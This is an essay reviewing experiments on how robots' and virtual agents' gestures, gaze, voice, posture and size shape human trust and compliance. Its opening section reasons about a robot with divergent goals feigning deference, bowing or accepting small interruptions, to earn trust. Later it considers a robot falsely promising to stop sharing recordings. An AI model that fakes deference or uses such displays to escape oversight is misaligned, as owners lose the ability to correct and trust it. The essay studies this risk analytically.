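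A machine might bear costs of its own if it pursued goals strategically. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* points out that human intervention costs a robot more the further its goals are from the human's, because the human will override more of what it is trying to do. Willingness to ask for human input could therefore signal that a robot's goals are close to the human's. The cost to a robot with close goals, c1, is below the cost to one with distant goals, c2, as an honest signal requires. But the robot has to actually give way, which is much more than bowing, and c2 still has to exceed G, the gain from being trusted. A robot with very different goals might accept a few small interruptions, at a cost of 2 each, if the trust it earned were worth 10 to it later.

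Robots that run the same software in the same conditions behave much alike, which favours honesty. An owner who films one bowing and then carrying on as before has learned something about all of them and can tell the other owners, whereas catching one wasp with a false badge reveals little about the next wasp. This makes p higher than it would be if each household had to find out alone, at least until the company sends out an update.

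## Do a machine's gaze, smile and voice change trust?

Robert Frank's account of emotion and commitment left open which signs strangers use to judge one another. In 2012 the psychologist David DeSteno, the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal, Frank and four colleagues published two experiments on this question, the first with pairs of people and the second with a robot.

### Four gestures and a robot called Nexi

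In the first experiment, 86 students formed pairs of strangers and talked for five minutes, either across a table or by text chat. Each pair then played the Give-Some Game from separate rooms. Each player had four tokens, each worth $1 if kept or $2 to the partner if given away. If both gave everything, each earned $8. A player who kept everything while the partner gave everything earned $12 and left the partner with nothing. Players also guessed how many tokens their partner would give. They learned about the game only after the conversation, so they could not have faked their behavior to influence it.

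Students who had talked face to face judged each other about 37 percent more accurately than those who had typed, a difference on the edge of statistical significance (p = .05). The two groups gave similar amounts.

To find out what they might have noticed, coders counted twelve behaviours in the videos, including smiles, nods and glances away. Touching the face, touching the hands, crossing the arms and leaning back predicted selfish play in combination, but none of the four did alone. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Who (and What) Can You Trust?*, DeSteno says there is "no one golden-cue" and that context and the coordination of movements matter. Four more of these gestures over the five minutes went with only about 0.15 fewer tokens given. The researchers had chosen the set partly because it fitted these students' choices, so they needed to test it on other people.

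They used a robot for the test because people make small movements without noticing. Even professional actors have trouble performing one gesture reliably while leaving out others, according to the MIT Media Lab, where Breazeal's group built the robot. Nexi, a four-foot humanoid with a movable face, could do this. Sixty-four people from the Boston area each talked with it for ten minutes. With 31 of them, Nexi made each of the four gestures one to three times. With the other 33, it made different conversational gestures and moved about as much overall. Two hidden operators ran the robot. One spoke for it in her own voice, without knowing which gestures the participant was seeing, and the other triggered its arms and torso. Each participant then played the Give-Some Game with Nexi as the supposed partner.

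People who had seen the four gestures rated Nexi about three-quarters of a point less trustworthy on a seven-point scale, but the gestures did not change how much they liked it. Those who trusted Nexi less expected fewer tokens from it and gave it fewer, by just under a fifth of a token for each point of trust. Multiplying these figures gives a loss of about 0.14 tokens out of four, so the gestures changed people's trust in Nexi more clearly than the number of tokens they gave it.

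In people, these gestures overlap with known signs of unease, and someone who feels uneasy with a stranger may also be less willing to share, which would explain why the gestures give some indication of how a person will play. Nexi's gestures gave no such indication, because the experimenters assigned them at random and they had no connection to how the robot would play. Participants seem to have applied to a robot what they had learned from people. The researchers left open whether participants thought Nexi had selfish intentions or reacted to the movements without thinking about them.

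Random assignment lets researchers conclude that a display caused a change in trust. It also ensures that the display carries no information about the machine. If two groups meet the same robot and trust it to different degrees, at least one group trusts it too much or too little. This reasoning applies to most of the experiments below.

### Trusting a robot and giving it money

Researchers use the word "trust" for several measurements. *Rated trust* is what people report on a questionnaire. For example, some items in *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust* (2023) measure whether people have faith that a robot will complete its task even when they are unsure. *Behavioural reliance* is what people do, such as following a robot's advice or leaving it to work alone. To tell whether trust is *calibrated*, a researcher also has to know how often the machine deserves it.

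People can comply with a machine for reasons other than trust, and their behaviour can differ from their ratings of it. Siegel (2009) measured both in *Persuasive Robotics*, using a robot from the same line as Nexi at the Museum of Science in Boston. Visitors received five one-dollar bills for taking part. The robot told them about its sensors and software, argued that technology was unevenly distributed around the world, and asked for a donation to the MIT Media Lab. Visitors could put any of their money in a box and then filled in a questionnaire.

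In one comparison, Siegel had some of the 113 visitors stand two and a half feet from the robot and the others five feet away. Men trusted the robot less when they stood close (p = .013), but they were just as likely to give it money. Women's trust ratings barely differed with distance. They donated somewhat less often up close, but the difference was not significant (p = .079). Whether distance seemed to matter more to men or to women therefore depended on whether one looked at the questionnaires or the donations.

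A handshake had the largest effect on donations, but the effect depended on whether visitors were alone. Without a handshake, about 73 percent of both lone and accompanied visitors donated. When the robot offered its hand, 32 of 33 accompanied visitors donated, but only 12 of 29 who were alone. Perhaps accompanied visitors found it awkward to refuse a robot in front of friends just after shaking its hand, and donated without trusting it more. But Siegel tested many combinations of visitor, robot and company, so this pattern may be due to chance. Visitors also chose whether to come alone, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

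Siegel's team also told some of the 82 visitors in this comparison that a person controlled the robot, and raised the curtain behind it to show them the operator. Siegel had expected this to reduce donations, but these visitors tended to give more than the others (p = .059), and their trust ratings did not reliably differ. At least in this setting, the robot did not need to seem autonomous to raise money.

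### Smiles, angry faces and touch

Harjunen, Spape and colleagues (2018), in *Persuaded by the machine*, tested whether a friendly manner would make people accept a bad deal. They used the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. People often refuse unfair offers even though it costs them money.

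Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and a glove that could squeeze the hand. One of eight characters sat across a virtual table, looking angry, neutral or happy. On some trials the character also reached out and touched the participant's hand, with or without a squeeze from the glove. The scene then disappeared and the offer appeared on a screen. A very unfair offer gave the participant between €2 and €6 out of €20. Each person played hundreds of rounds over about two and a half hours, and their choices affected their pay. The analysis covered 56 people, after the researchers excluded one for a technical fault and nine who accepted almost every offer.

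| Offer to the participant | Share accepted |
| --- | --- |
| Very unfair (€2–6) | 20% |
| Somewhat unfair (€7–8) | 69% |
| Fair (€10) | 94% |
| Generous (€11–15) | 94% |

Participants accepted more offers from happy characters than from angry ones, but this doesn't show that smiling itself increased acceptance. Neutral faces also did better than angry ones, and the paper reports no test of happy faces against neutral ones. Harjunen and colleagues summarise the result as smiles increasing compliance with unfair offers. Yet the gap between happy and angry faces was wider for fair and generous offers than for unfair ones. If smiles worked by making people more willing to accept a bad deal, they should have mattered most when the deal was bad. The researchers suggest that participants were punishing characters for looking angry, even when they lost out by doing so.

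The evidence for touch fits persuasion better. A touch with a squeeze raised the odds of accepting a very unfair offer by a factor of 1.2 (p = .03). From a 20 percent acceptance rate, that is about three more acceptances per hundred offers. A touch that participants only saw made no significant difference. In further analyses, touch most influenced people who were less sensitive to injustice and less responsive to rewards. The researchers had predicted the result for injustice but expected the opposite for rewards.

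This experiment measured compliance, not trust. The offer was shown on the screen in figures, so participants did not have to rely on the character. The touch effect is therefore harder to defend as a sensible use of evidence than Nexi's effect, because participants had to guess how Nexi would play.

People's response to a smile also depends on whom they think they are dealing with. Harjunen and colleagues cite earlier work by Celso de Melo and others in which people cooperated more with virtual characters that smiled after cooperation. The effect was much stronger when participants believed a human controlled the character, though it did not require that belief. This is what one would expect if people treat a smile partly as evidence of someone's intentions.

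Faces can affect trust even when they do not move. In *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness* (2025), participants at the University of Sheffield sat facing Furhat, a robot head, and rated eight versions of its face that differed in eye size, eye shape and eyebrow thickness. Faces with round eyes averaged 4.31 for trustworthiness, and those with narrow eyes averaged 3.75. The most trusted face had small round eyes and thin eyebrows. Participants' decisions about how much money to invest with each version supported the ratings. The robot was otherwise the same, so a company could gain trust by changing the shape of its robot's eyes without changing how the robot behaves.

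But more expression is not always better. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a systematic review of eeriness and trust, includes an experiment with a computer-generated talking head. Adding head movement and facial expressions made it more believable and less eerie overall, though the expressions themselves added a little eeriness.

### Showing a need

A display can also change behaviour by making a machine's request clear. In *Emotional Expression in Persuasion by Quadruped Virtual Agents* (Sumi and Osawa, 2026), 16 students wore mixed-reality headsets that placed a virtual dog, cat or horse in the real room. The animals were designed to get the students to throw away some trash, put food in a dish or stop using a smartphone. In the expressive versions, an animal looked at the student, made a sound, showed sadness or need, walked to the relevant object and looked back and forth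 between objects such as the food and the dish. In the comparison version, a dog only barked.

None of the students fed the dog that only barked, while between 50 and 62.5 percent fed the expressive animals. Only 3 of the 16 understood that the barking dog wanted food, compared with 9 to 16 for the others. The versions did not differ significantly in the smartphone task, which had no object for the animal to walk to. Giving each species its own style of movement did not consistently help.

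The title attributes the effect to emotional expression, but the experiment cannot separate this from the effect of walking and pointing, because the barking dog did neither. A neutral animal that walked to the dish and looked at the food might have worked just as well. The smartphone result suggests this, since the animals there could still show emotion but had nothing to point at. Sumi and Osawa did not measure trust, and the students could put food in a dish without it. Still, a virtual dog does not get hungry, so at least half of the students acted on a need that did not exist. It is unclear how many did so out of sympathy and how many because they had worked out what they were expected to do.

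### Copying a person's movements

*Digital chameleons* (Bailenson and Yee, 2005) reported one of the best-known early results on persuasion by a software-driven character. A character in virtual reality presented an argument to each participant while either copying their head movements four seconds later or replaying those of an earlier participant. The mimicking character was more persuasive and received better ratings, although participants could not tell that it was copying them. The software copied every movement regardless of what it meant. According to the British Psychological Society, the researchers recognised that companies could use such mimicry to manipulate people, whether subtly or obviously.

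Later results are less favourable. Hale and Hamilton (2016), in *Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations*, ran two studies with avatars that copied people's head and torso movements. In the first, 50 people reported more rapport with avatars that mimicked them, whether the avatars copied them after one second or three. For the second, they registered their methods and analysis in advance, so they could not later choose the analysis that gave the most interesting result. In that study, 40 people each met four avatars, two of which mimicked them. Mimicry had no detectable effect on rapport, rated trust or behaviour in a maze task designed to measure trust.

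Experiments with physical robots have also had mixed results. *Brain-Robot Interface for Exercise Mimicry* (2025) lists several positive findings. In one, people gave higher trust ratings to a robot that did not look human when it moved in time with them. *Mechanical Chameleons* (Jonell, Deichler and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Ghazali and others in which a robot that copied people's head movements seemed more likeable but not more persuasive. Praise from the robot did seem to increase its influence.

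Jonell and colleagues also ran their own pilot study with the Furhat robot. Twelve people ranked items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, and the robot suggested up to three changes. Participants accepted an average of 1.6 suggestions when the robot kept its face still, 1.5 when it copied their expressions and head movements after four seconds, and 1.4 when it replayed movements from an unrelated conversation. Trust ratings were also nearly identical, at about 5 out of 7. One participant found the copying robot the most "life-like and sincere", while another reported feeling tricked by it. Twelve people are far too few to show that mimicry has no effect, but the pilot provides no evidence of a large one.

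Some of the disagreement may come from what each study measured. Bailenson and Yee measured agreement with an argument, Hale and Hamilton measured rapport and trust, and the virtual counsellor described earlier was rated on empathy, which mimicry did not reliably raise. *Using mimicry of body movements by a virtual agent* compared people with and without schizophrenia. Mimicry made both groups more comfortable according to one question out of three, but it did not make them more willing to meet the character again. When a study includes many questions, at least one will often show a positive result by chance. The preregistered experiment deserves more weight than the others because its analysis was fixed in advance, though with 40 people it could have missed a small effect.

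People may also mistake mimicry for a sign of a human mind. In *Detecting digital chameleons*, Bailenson, Yee and colleagues (2008) had pairs of people try to tell which of two sources of simple movement was the other person and which was a computer. When the computer copied their own movements, they did worse than chance, which means they tended to mistake it for the other person. A robot that copies a nod gives honest evidence that its cameras are following the person's head, but not that it agrees. This experiment suggests that people easily read more into the copying.

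### Being watched

Gaze can change decisions without making people trust a robot more. In *Robot pressure*, Stanton and Stevens (2014) had 59 psychology students play a computer version of the shell game with Nao, a small humanoid robot. A ball disappeared under one of three cups, which moved around for four seconds, and the robot asked the student where the ball was. It looked at the student while asking on half of the 48 trials and at the screen on the rest. On 16 trials, the robot also volunteered an opinion, set to help on eight and mislead on the other eight. Students could keep or change their answer.

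Students changed to the robot's answer on 16 percent of the slowest trials and 32 percent of the fastest. Stanton and Stevens had predicted that the robot's gaze would make students more likely to change, but it did so only on the fastest trials. On the three easier levels, students were less likely to accept the robot's answer when it had looked at them. The researchers suggest that being looked at makes people more willing to go along with a reasonable request and less willing to go along with an unreasonable one, such as giving up an answer they are sure of.

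Gaze also affected the answers the students gave before the robot offered an opinion. They answered 0.6 seconds sooner when it looked at them, and they did worse on the faster trials. Stanton and Stevens compare this to the way an audience helps people with easy tasks and hinders them with hard ones. Feeling hurried could also explain the result on the fastest trials. Hurried students may have been less sure of their answers and so more open to any suggestion, without trusting the robot more.

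This experiment comes closer than most to measuring calibrated trust, because the robot's advice was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Suppose a student finds the ball on 90 percent of easy trials. When set to help, the robot contradicts only wrong answers, so it disagrees once in ten trials. When set to mislead, it disagrees every time. Over ten trials of each kind, it is therefore right in only one of its 11 disagreements. If the student finds the ball half the time, the robot is right in one disagreement out of three. The students could not have known these figures, since the game did not tell them after each trial who had been right. They still listened to the robot more when the cups moved fast, which made sense because their own answers were more likely to be wrong. The robot's gaze gave them no reason to listen more or less, since it looked one way on a random half of the trials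 and another way on the rest.

People may trust a robot less when it stares at them than when it looks away. A follow-up with a similar task, *Don't stare at me* (2017), compared a robot that looked away, one that stared constantly and one that looked at the participant only when it disagreed. Women were least likely to accept the answers of the robot that stared. The researchers had expected looking only during disagreements to work best, but it did no better than looking away.

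Yet Bailenson, Beall and colleagues (2005) had found in *Transformed social interaction augmented gaze and social influence* that more gaze could persuade women. A human presenter, seen as an avatar, read a persuasive passage to two listeners. Software made the avatar appear to each listener to be looking only at him or her, which no physical speaker can do. Women agreed with the message more when they saw this than when they saw other kinds of gaze. The speaker was human and was making an argument, whereas the staring robot was disputing what the women had just seen. Either difference could explain the opposite results.

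Even the effect of gaze on response speed varies. Nao's gaze made students answer faster, while *The Robot in the Room* (2023) describes an experiment in which eye contact with another humanoid, iCub, made people slower to decide. A designer cannot assume that owners will trust a robot more if it looks at them, or even that they will react the same way from one task to the next.

### Voice

A voice conveys both a machine's words and its manner, so an experimenter has to keep the words the same while changing the sound. Siegel came close to this in the museum by having a man and a woman record the same script for a robot whose body and movements did not change. Among the 87 visitors compared, men trusted the robot more with the female voice (p = .011) and were more likely to give it money. Women's trust ratings and donations differed little between the two voices. But Siegel used only one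 man's recording and one woman's, so the men may have preferred this woman's delivery to this man's.

Happy-sounding speech has a clearer effect. Ilaria Torre, who also worked on the Furhat pilot, tested it with other colleagues in a study published in 2020. Players in an investment game repeatedly decided how much money to entrust to a virtual agent, which could return some of it or keep most of it. They entrusted more to an agent whose voice sounded as if the speaker was smiling, and continued to do so over repeated rounds even when the agent's behaviour showed that it was not trustworthy. Because these players, unlike the people who met Nexi, could see how their partner behaved, this is the most direct sign that a display can produce overtrust.

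It is less clear whether people can hear personality in a synthetic voice. For *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions*, Hackney, Guarenti Zangari and colleagues (2026) made four synthetic voices from recordings of two men and two women, one introvert and one extrovert of each gender. Each of 388 computing students listened to either the male or the female pair read the same passage, which took almost five minutes, and rated how extroverted each voice sounded. The students could tell the female voices apart but not the male ones. The introverted man had a noticeable Southern accent, which may have hidden the difference. Because the study used only one voice of each kind, it could not separate the effects of gender, personality and each speaker's individual habits.

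Hackney and colleagues, who did not measure trust themselves, reviewed earlier work on whether people trust voices that match their own personality. The results are mixed. Drivers liked and trusted an in-car assistant more when its personality matched theirs. But in a separate study of a mental health program, matching a virtual human's vocal extroversion to the user's changed neither users' ratings nor how well the program worked. Changing pitch alone also left ratings of trustworthiness unchanged in the study of 46 synthetic voices described earlier. No simple way to make a voice trustworthy has emerged, though the happy voice is the best candidate so far.

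### How far these results reach

Most of these studies measured either what people said or what they did, and few collected evidence on whether the trust was deserved.

| Study | Rated trust in the machine | Behaviour | Evidence on calibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nexi experiment | Yes | Tokens given | None, since Nexi had no way of playing that people could get right or wrong |
| Siegel | Yes | Donations | None |
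| Harjunen and colleagues | No | Offers accepted | None, since the terms were on the screen |
| *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness* | Yes | Money invested | None |
| Hale and Hamilton | Yes | Choices in a maze | None |
| Jonell and colleagues | Yes | Suggestions accepted | Little, though an expert ranking defined the best order |
| Stanton and Stevens | No | Answers changed, help requested | Some, since the robot was right or wrong by design |
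| Sumi and Osawa | No | Tasks carried out | None |
| Hackney and colleagues | No | None | None |

Small samples make the positive results less certain as well as the null ones. With about 32 people in each group, as in the Nexi experiment, researchers have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.7 standard deviations or larger. The difference in Nexi's rated trustworthiness was closer to 0.5. If the true difference is that size, an exact repetition would reach statistical significance only a little more than half the time. Small studies that do reach significance also tend to overestimate the effect, because studies in which chance makes the effect look smaller are less likely to reach significance or be published. The finding may well be right, but the estimate of 0.74 points is probably too high.

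Hidden operators ran Nexi, Siegel's robot, Nao and Jonell's Furhat, usually choosing among scripted lines and movements. This kept the conversations consistent and kept speech recognition failures out of the results, but it also meant that participants were judging robots that could follow a conversation better than most robots of the time. Jonell's robot still had no scripted answer to some ordinary questions, such as how far 200 miles is in kilometres. Jonell and colleagues suspected that such failures had weakened its influence regardless of its facial expressions.

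Novelty is another problem. Siegel's team invited museum visitors to see one of MIT's latest robots, and most participants in the other studies also met their machine only once, in a laboratory. People who have never dealt with a robot have little to judge it by except its manner. Yet in a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) cited by Stanton and Stevens, a robot's reliable performance affected trust more than any of its other characteristics. An owner who has told a home robot to stop fifty times knows something about how reliably it performs, which a museum visitor could not know, and may no longer notice whether it bows.

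But experience helps only if the owner can see when the robot fails and connects the failure with the display. Torre's players saw the results of every round and still favoured the smiling voice. The owner of a home robot can see just as easily that it is still clearing papers. But if the robot bows and says it will stop sharing recordings with its manufacturer, the owner has almost no way to tell whether it does, so the first impression may never change.

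## Do people give way to dominant machines or trust submissive ones?

A designer who wants people to cooperate with a home robot could make it look commanding or meek. Either might work, since people often obey those who seem to be in charge and relax around those who seem harmless. Researchers have tried both with machines, and have mostly measured whether people then complied with the machine's requests. Compliance matters to companies that use these machines to sell things, but it is an odd test of a submissive display, which suggests that the machine will do what the person wants.

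### Do people see rank in a machine?

In *Bossy or Wimpy*, Bee, Pollock and colleagues (2010) compared gaze with wording. They used an animated butler called Alfred that recommended restaurants. In the dominant version, Alfred stared at the viewer while speaking. In the submissive version, it bowed its head and alternated between looking at the viewer and looking away, for about half a second at a time. A text generator supplied eight recommendations, two each in an agreeable, disagreeable, extroverted and introverted style. Nineteen native English speakers watched every recommendation with both kinds of gaze and rated the speaker's dominance and personality.

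The stare made Alfred seem more dominant (p = .01). Disagreeable wording, such as calling a pizzeria's ambience mediocre, had a stronger effect (p < .001), while extroverted wording had none. A bowed head may therefore do little to make an avatar seem submissive if its wording is rude.

People can also see rank in a machine with no human features. In *Communicating Dominance in a Nonanthropomorphic Robot Using Locomotion* (2019), 25 people judged a mobile robot by how it moved. The researchers drew on improvised theatre, where actors learn to play high or low status. Participants saw the robot as higher in status when it moved quickly and animatedly in the foreground than when it moved slowly at the edge of the scene. Low status did not make the robot more appealing, as participants used fewer negative emotion words for the high-status style, except when the robot was leaving.

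*Robot Dominance Expression Through Parameter-based Behaviour Modulation* (Peters, Broekens and colleagues, 2019) describes software that adjusts how dominant any movement of the small humanoid robot Nao looks, on a scale from −1 (most submissive) to 1 (most dominant). At 1, the head tilts up, the arms move away from the body and the legs straighten. At −1, the head drops, the arms come in and the knees bend. When 772 people rated photographs of eleven postures for dominance on a five-point scale, the expanded versions averaged 3.26 and the compact ones 2.69. Another 31 people watched the physical robot make ten gestures and rated the expanded versions 5.6 and the compact ones 4.58 on a nine-point scale. Engineers can apply the method to existing gestures without changing the robot's planner.

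Looking submissive may make a robot seem less capable. In *Power-Posing Robots*, Stein, Cimander and Appel (2022) showed edited photographs of the robot Nao to 204 people. In the expansive poses, Nao stood with its hands on its hips or sat with its hands behind its head, looking straight at the viewer with its head slightly raised. In the constrictive poses, it held its arms together in front of its body, lowered its head and looked away. The researchers also made it appear either 55 or 160 centimetres tall.

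On seven-point scales, the expansive robot averaged 3.09 for dominance and 4.17 for competence, compared with 2.01 and 3.31 for the constrictive one. Pose made no significant difference to how threatening or eerie the robot seemed, although Stein and colleagues had predicted that the expansive robot would score higher on both. Size made no difference to any of the ratings.

The absence of threat fits the research on human posture, because Stein and colleagues did not test the dominance display, which combines a lowered head with a direct gaze. Their robot also seemed fairly harmless in every pose, with threat ratings averaging about 2.5, so a meek posture had little threat to remove. They also point out that a photograph of an adult-sized robot may not affect people as the real machine would.

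### Bargaining with a machine, and walking past one

People may rate a machine as dominant and still ignore it. The clearest sign that dominance can change decisions comes from a negotiation experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues, *Dominant and submissive nonverbal behavior of virtual agents*. The agents used either dominant or submissive gestures and postures while trying to persuade people to accept their suggestions. *Towards Understanding the Effect of Voice on Human-Agent Negotiation* (Mania, Miedema and colleagues, 2020) reports that the dominant agents persuaded older people more often than the submissive ones did. Young adults showed no such difference. If the result holds up, it matters because older people are among the main intended users of companion and care robots. But this age difference comes from a single experiment, and nobody yet has a well-tested explanation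 for it.

Mania and colleagues tested whether a dominant voice would have a similar effect without a body. An actor recorded a phone seller's lines twice, once in a low, clipped and slightly aggressive voice and once in a higher, calm and friendly one. Sixteen listeners rated the first voice 6.8 for dominance on a nine-point scale and the second 3.9. They rated the second warmer (5.8 against 3.1) and the two equally competent. In the main experiment, 121 people haggled online over the price, warranty and service contract of a phone, with a €50 bonus for whoever got the best deal.

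The voice had no significant overall effect on the deals people reached or on how they felt about the seller. When the researchers separated people who called themselves competitive negotiators from those who called themselves collaborative, the competitive ones negotiated for fewer rounds with the dominant voice, and the collaborative ones thought the dominant seller was less fair. However, these were the only two positive results among the 28 comparisons at this stage, which included those for the seller's bargaining tactics, and chance alone would produce one or two at the usual threshold of .05.

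Manner may matter less when people can see what a machine does. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other chooses, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. *With or against Each Other?* reports an experiment in which 80 students and older people played this game with a virtual agent. The agent's choices affected what people did, but its cooperative body language did not make them cooperate more. People who want to do well in the game should respond this way. In Torre's investment game, by contrast, players went on favouring a smiling voice after its owner had let them down.

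A person and a robot can also need the same floor space. In *Safe Spot* (Hashimoto, Hagens and colleagues, 2024), 21 people each walked past Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, 32 times. Half the encounters were head-on in a corridor 1.2 metres wide, and half were at a crossing. The dominant version of Spot trotted on straight legs with its arm raised, while the submissive version crept along on bent legs with its arm pulled in.

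Participants rated the submissive robot safer than the dominant one, at 3.5 out of 5 against 3.2 (p < .001). Eleven of the 21 described the dominant one more negatively, with words such as "intimidating", "rude" and "arrogant". But Spot's posture had no detectable effect on how people walked, including how much distance they kept in the corridor and whether they went first at the crossing. They went first in 81.5 percent of crossing trials. When people met the robot head-on, they did most of the stepping aside, while Spot kept closer to a straight line.

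The researchers gave both versions the same top speed and the same half-metre margin around obstacles. One participant still took the lower robot to be more cautious and wrote, "I assume it will detect me on time", inferring something about Spot's software from the bend in its legs. Another thought of a stalking animal that "might pounce" and did not expect the crouching robot to move out of the way, an expectation closer to what Spot did in the corridor.

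### Robots in charge

A machine can have high rank because of its role, whatever its posture. Saunderson and Nejat (2021), in *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, studied this with Pepper, a child-sized humanoid robot. Participants answered difficult memory and attention tasks, heard a suggestion from Pepper and then gave a final answer. The University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures* describes Pepper's two roles. For some of the 32 volunteers, Pepper was the experimenter and the only "person" they dealt with. For the others, Saunderson was the experimenter and Pepper was there to help. Everyone did the tasks twice, once with Pepper offering money for correct answers and once with it imposing penalties for wrong ones.

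Pepper had more influence as a helper than as the experimenter, and more when it offered rewards than when it threatened penalties. According to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, the helper was about 60 percent persuasive with both men and women. As the experimenter, Pepper was about 45 percent persuasive with women and 25 percent with men. Saunderson suggests that people may not accept a robot as a legitimate authority, and that men in particular may have felt it threatened their status. Only 16 people met Pepper in each role, so the difference between men and women could easily be due to chance.

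Another possible explanation for the main result is that people who met Pepper alone listened less because nobody had vouched for the robot, not because it ranked above them. *Authoritative Robots* observes that robots in experiments usually get their authority from a human, such as an experimenter who introduces them. The helper had that advantage because Saunderson was there to present it. According to Popular Science, people who met Pepper alone looked around the room for a human, and most were visibly uncomfortable for up to two minutes.

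An experiment with avatars had the opposite result. Kantharaju, De Franco and colleagues (2018), in *Is Two Better than One?*, showed 209 people videos in which virtual characters recommended the film each person had least wanted to see. The authoritative characters were film critics in their late forties who wore formal clothes, frowned, seldom smiled, stood with their hands on their hips and pointed. The peers looked like students, dressed casually and smiled often. Participants rated the authoritative characters as more forceful than the peers, but also as more helpful, credible and persuasive.

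The critics also spoke more formally and cited better sources, so their posture may have had little effect. People were also poor judges of what had persuaded them. They felt most persuaded when two characters addressed them directly, but their interest in the film rose most when they watched one character persuade another (by 0.60 points, compared with 0.41). The differences between the settings were not statistically significant, so the researchers describe this only as a tendency.

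The distinction between prestige and dominance may explain why the critics succeeded and Pepper did not. A film critic has relevant knowledge and no power over the viewer, so people can defer out of respect. Pepper had the power to impose penalties but had given people no reason to think it was good at memory puzzles. Other evidence is too mixed to settle the matter. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) cites one study in which people were less likely to comply with punishments from a robot, and another in which people working with a human and a robot were influenced more by whichever had authority.

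A robot can also gain influence by seeming sure of itself. In *Sense and Sensibility*, González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2025) had 40 Swedish secondary school students discuss eight true-or-false statements about electric circuits with the robot head Furhat. When Furhat acted certain, it smiled openly, looked straight at the student, nodded slowly, spoke 10 percent faster than normal and used phrases like "I'm convinced". When it acted uncertain, it paused, tilted its head, half closed its eyes, pursed its lips, spoke 10 percent slower and used phrases like "I might be wrong".

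Students agreed with the robot in 94.4 percent of cases when it acted certain, 82.6 percent when it was neutral and 71.4 percent when it acted uncertain. The uncertain manner, which overlaps with low-status behaviour, reduced the robot's influence on what students believed. González-Oliveras and colleagues conclude that educational robots should show as much certainty as their information deserves.

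In the experiment, how certain Furhat acted did not show whether its answer was correct. It was right on every question where it acted certain or uncertain, and it gave its two wrong answers while acting neutral. A student who became more sceptical when the robot hesitated was therefore doubting a correct answer. The students could not have known that, and the same caution would have helped them with a robot that hesitated only when it was likely to be wrong.

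### What meekness does for a machine

A submissive machine might benefit by seeming less threatening, getting help more readily, or being watched less closely. The evidence for the first benefit is fairly good when the robot is physically present. Participants felt safer with the crouching Spot, and *A Matter of Height* (Faber, Grishko and colleagues, 2025) found that people were more comfortable with a small robot. The robot was a service table on wheels with no face or voice, built from stackable modules so that the researchers could make it 95 or 132 centimetres tall without changing anything else.

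Forty-four students in Israel each did a short computer task and heard that the experiment was over. While they waited for their course credit, either a short or a tall table rolled in, carrying a tablet displaying a request to volunteer for a 300-question survey, which they could stop after any page of 25 questions. About as many students picked up the tablet from the short table as from the tall one (17 and 15 out of 22), but they answered an average of 132.9 questions for the short table and 80.6 for the tall one. Discomfort averaged 1.87 out of 9 with the short table and 2.74 with the tall one. The differences in questions answered and discomfort were both borderline significant (p = .05).

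Each student may have given the short robot about 52 more answers than the tall one. The students did not rate the short robot as any warmer, which suggests that their extra help did not come from thinking it meant well. They often called it cute or nice. Faber and colleagues also suggest that people may have seen it as vulnerable or childlike, but they found no evidence of this in the interviews.

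Height is a rough substitute for a bow, and its effect differs when a person speaks through the robot. Faber and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with telepresence robots, which show a remote operator on a screen. People who talked to a robot shorter than themselves felt more dominant and gave its operator less authority. A small body may therefore weaken a human speaker's position but still help a robot get a favour from people.

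Robots can also get help by appealing to people's feelings. Saunderson told Popular Science about an earlier study in which emotional requests like Pepper's, such as saying it would be sad if the person did not help, worked better than rational ones, even though participants knew the robot had no such feelings. Faber and colleagues cite another experiment in which people responded sooner to a request to evacuate when the robot showed nervousness and fear, though this display may have worked as a warning about the danger rather than as a plea.

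There is much less evidence on whether a meek manner makes people less watchful. None of the experiments described here measured how often people check on a machine, how quickly they notice that it has ignored them, or how much they let it do unsupervised. The most relevant is the Spot experiment, in which people reported feeling safer near the crouching robot but did not walk any closer to it. However, they were passing a heavy machine in a narrow space and had been told not to collide with it, so they had less freedom to stop paying attention than someone reading in the next room while a robot clears the kitchen.

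Meekness may also make people trust a machine's advice less but grant its requests more readily. The constrictive Nao seemed less competent and people agreed less with the hesitant Furhat, but the short table got people to do more work. An owner might therefore doubt what a humble robot says about electric circuits and still do it a favour. No experiment has tested both effects with the same robot. If the pattern is real, companies have a reason to make products that give advice look confident and products that ask for things, such as personal data or a subscription, look small.

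### Female agents and deference

People can penalise women socially for dominant behaviour without penalising men for it. Researchers call this *backlash*. In *Virtual Backlash*, Wessler, Schneeberger and colleagues (2022) cite a meta-analysis of 63 studies in which people liked dominant women less than dominant men and thought them less suitable for a job. They then tested whether avatars face the same backlash.

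In one experiment, 223 German speakers watched a video of a virtual career coach called Luca, who offered five sessions at €60 each. Luca was male or female and used either large or small gestures, but always said the same words. Afterwards, participants rated Luca on seven-point scales and said how much they would pay for all five sessions.

| | Male, small gestures | Male, large gestures | Female, small gestures | Female, large gestures |
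| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dominance | 3.31 | 3.70 | 3.57 | 4.00 |
| Liking | 4.03 | 4.40 | 4.21 | 3.60 |
| Competence | 4.22 | 4.80 | 4.42 | 4.35 |
| Average offer | €171 | €158 | €158 | €159 |

Large gestures made the female coach less likeable, and participants liked her less than the male coach who used the same gestures. Large gestures also made the male coach seem more competent, but not the female coach. None of this reliably changed the offers, though in an exploratory analysis, men offered the female coach more when she used large gestures (€178 versus €99).

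There are reasons to be careful with the result. Wessler and colleagues used one male and one female character, whose clothes and hair differed, and they acknowledge that the large gestures may have looked less natural on the woman. The meta-analysis had found backlash against women who were openly assertive, but not against those who showed dominance only through subtle behaviour such as gestures, so it is a little surprising that an avatar's gestures were enough to cause it. In an earlier experiment, where virtual employees negotiated their salaries, people found assertive agents less friendly whatever their gender. The offers are also weak evidence that backlash costs nothing, since nobody had to pay what they offered.

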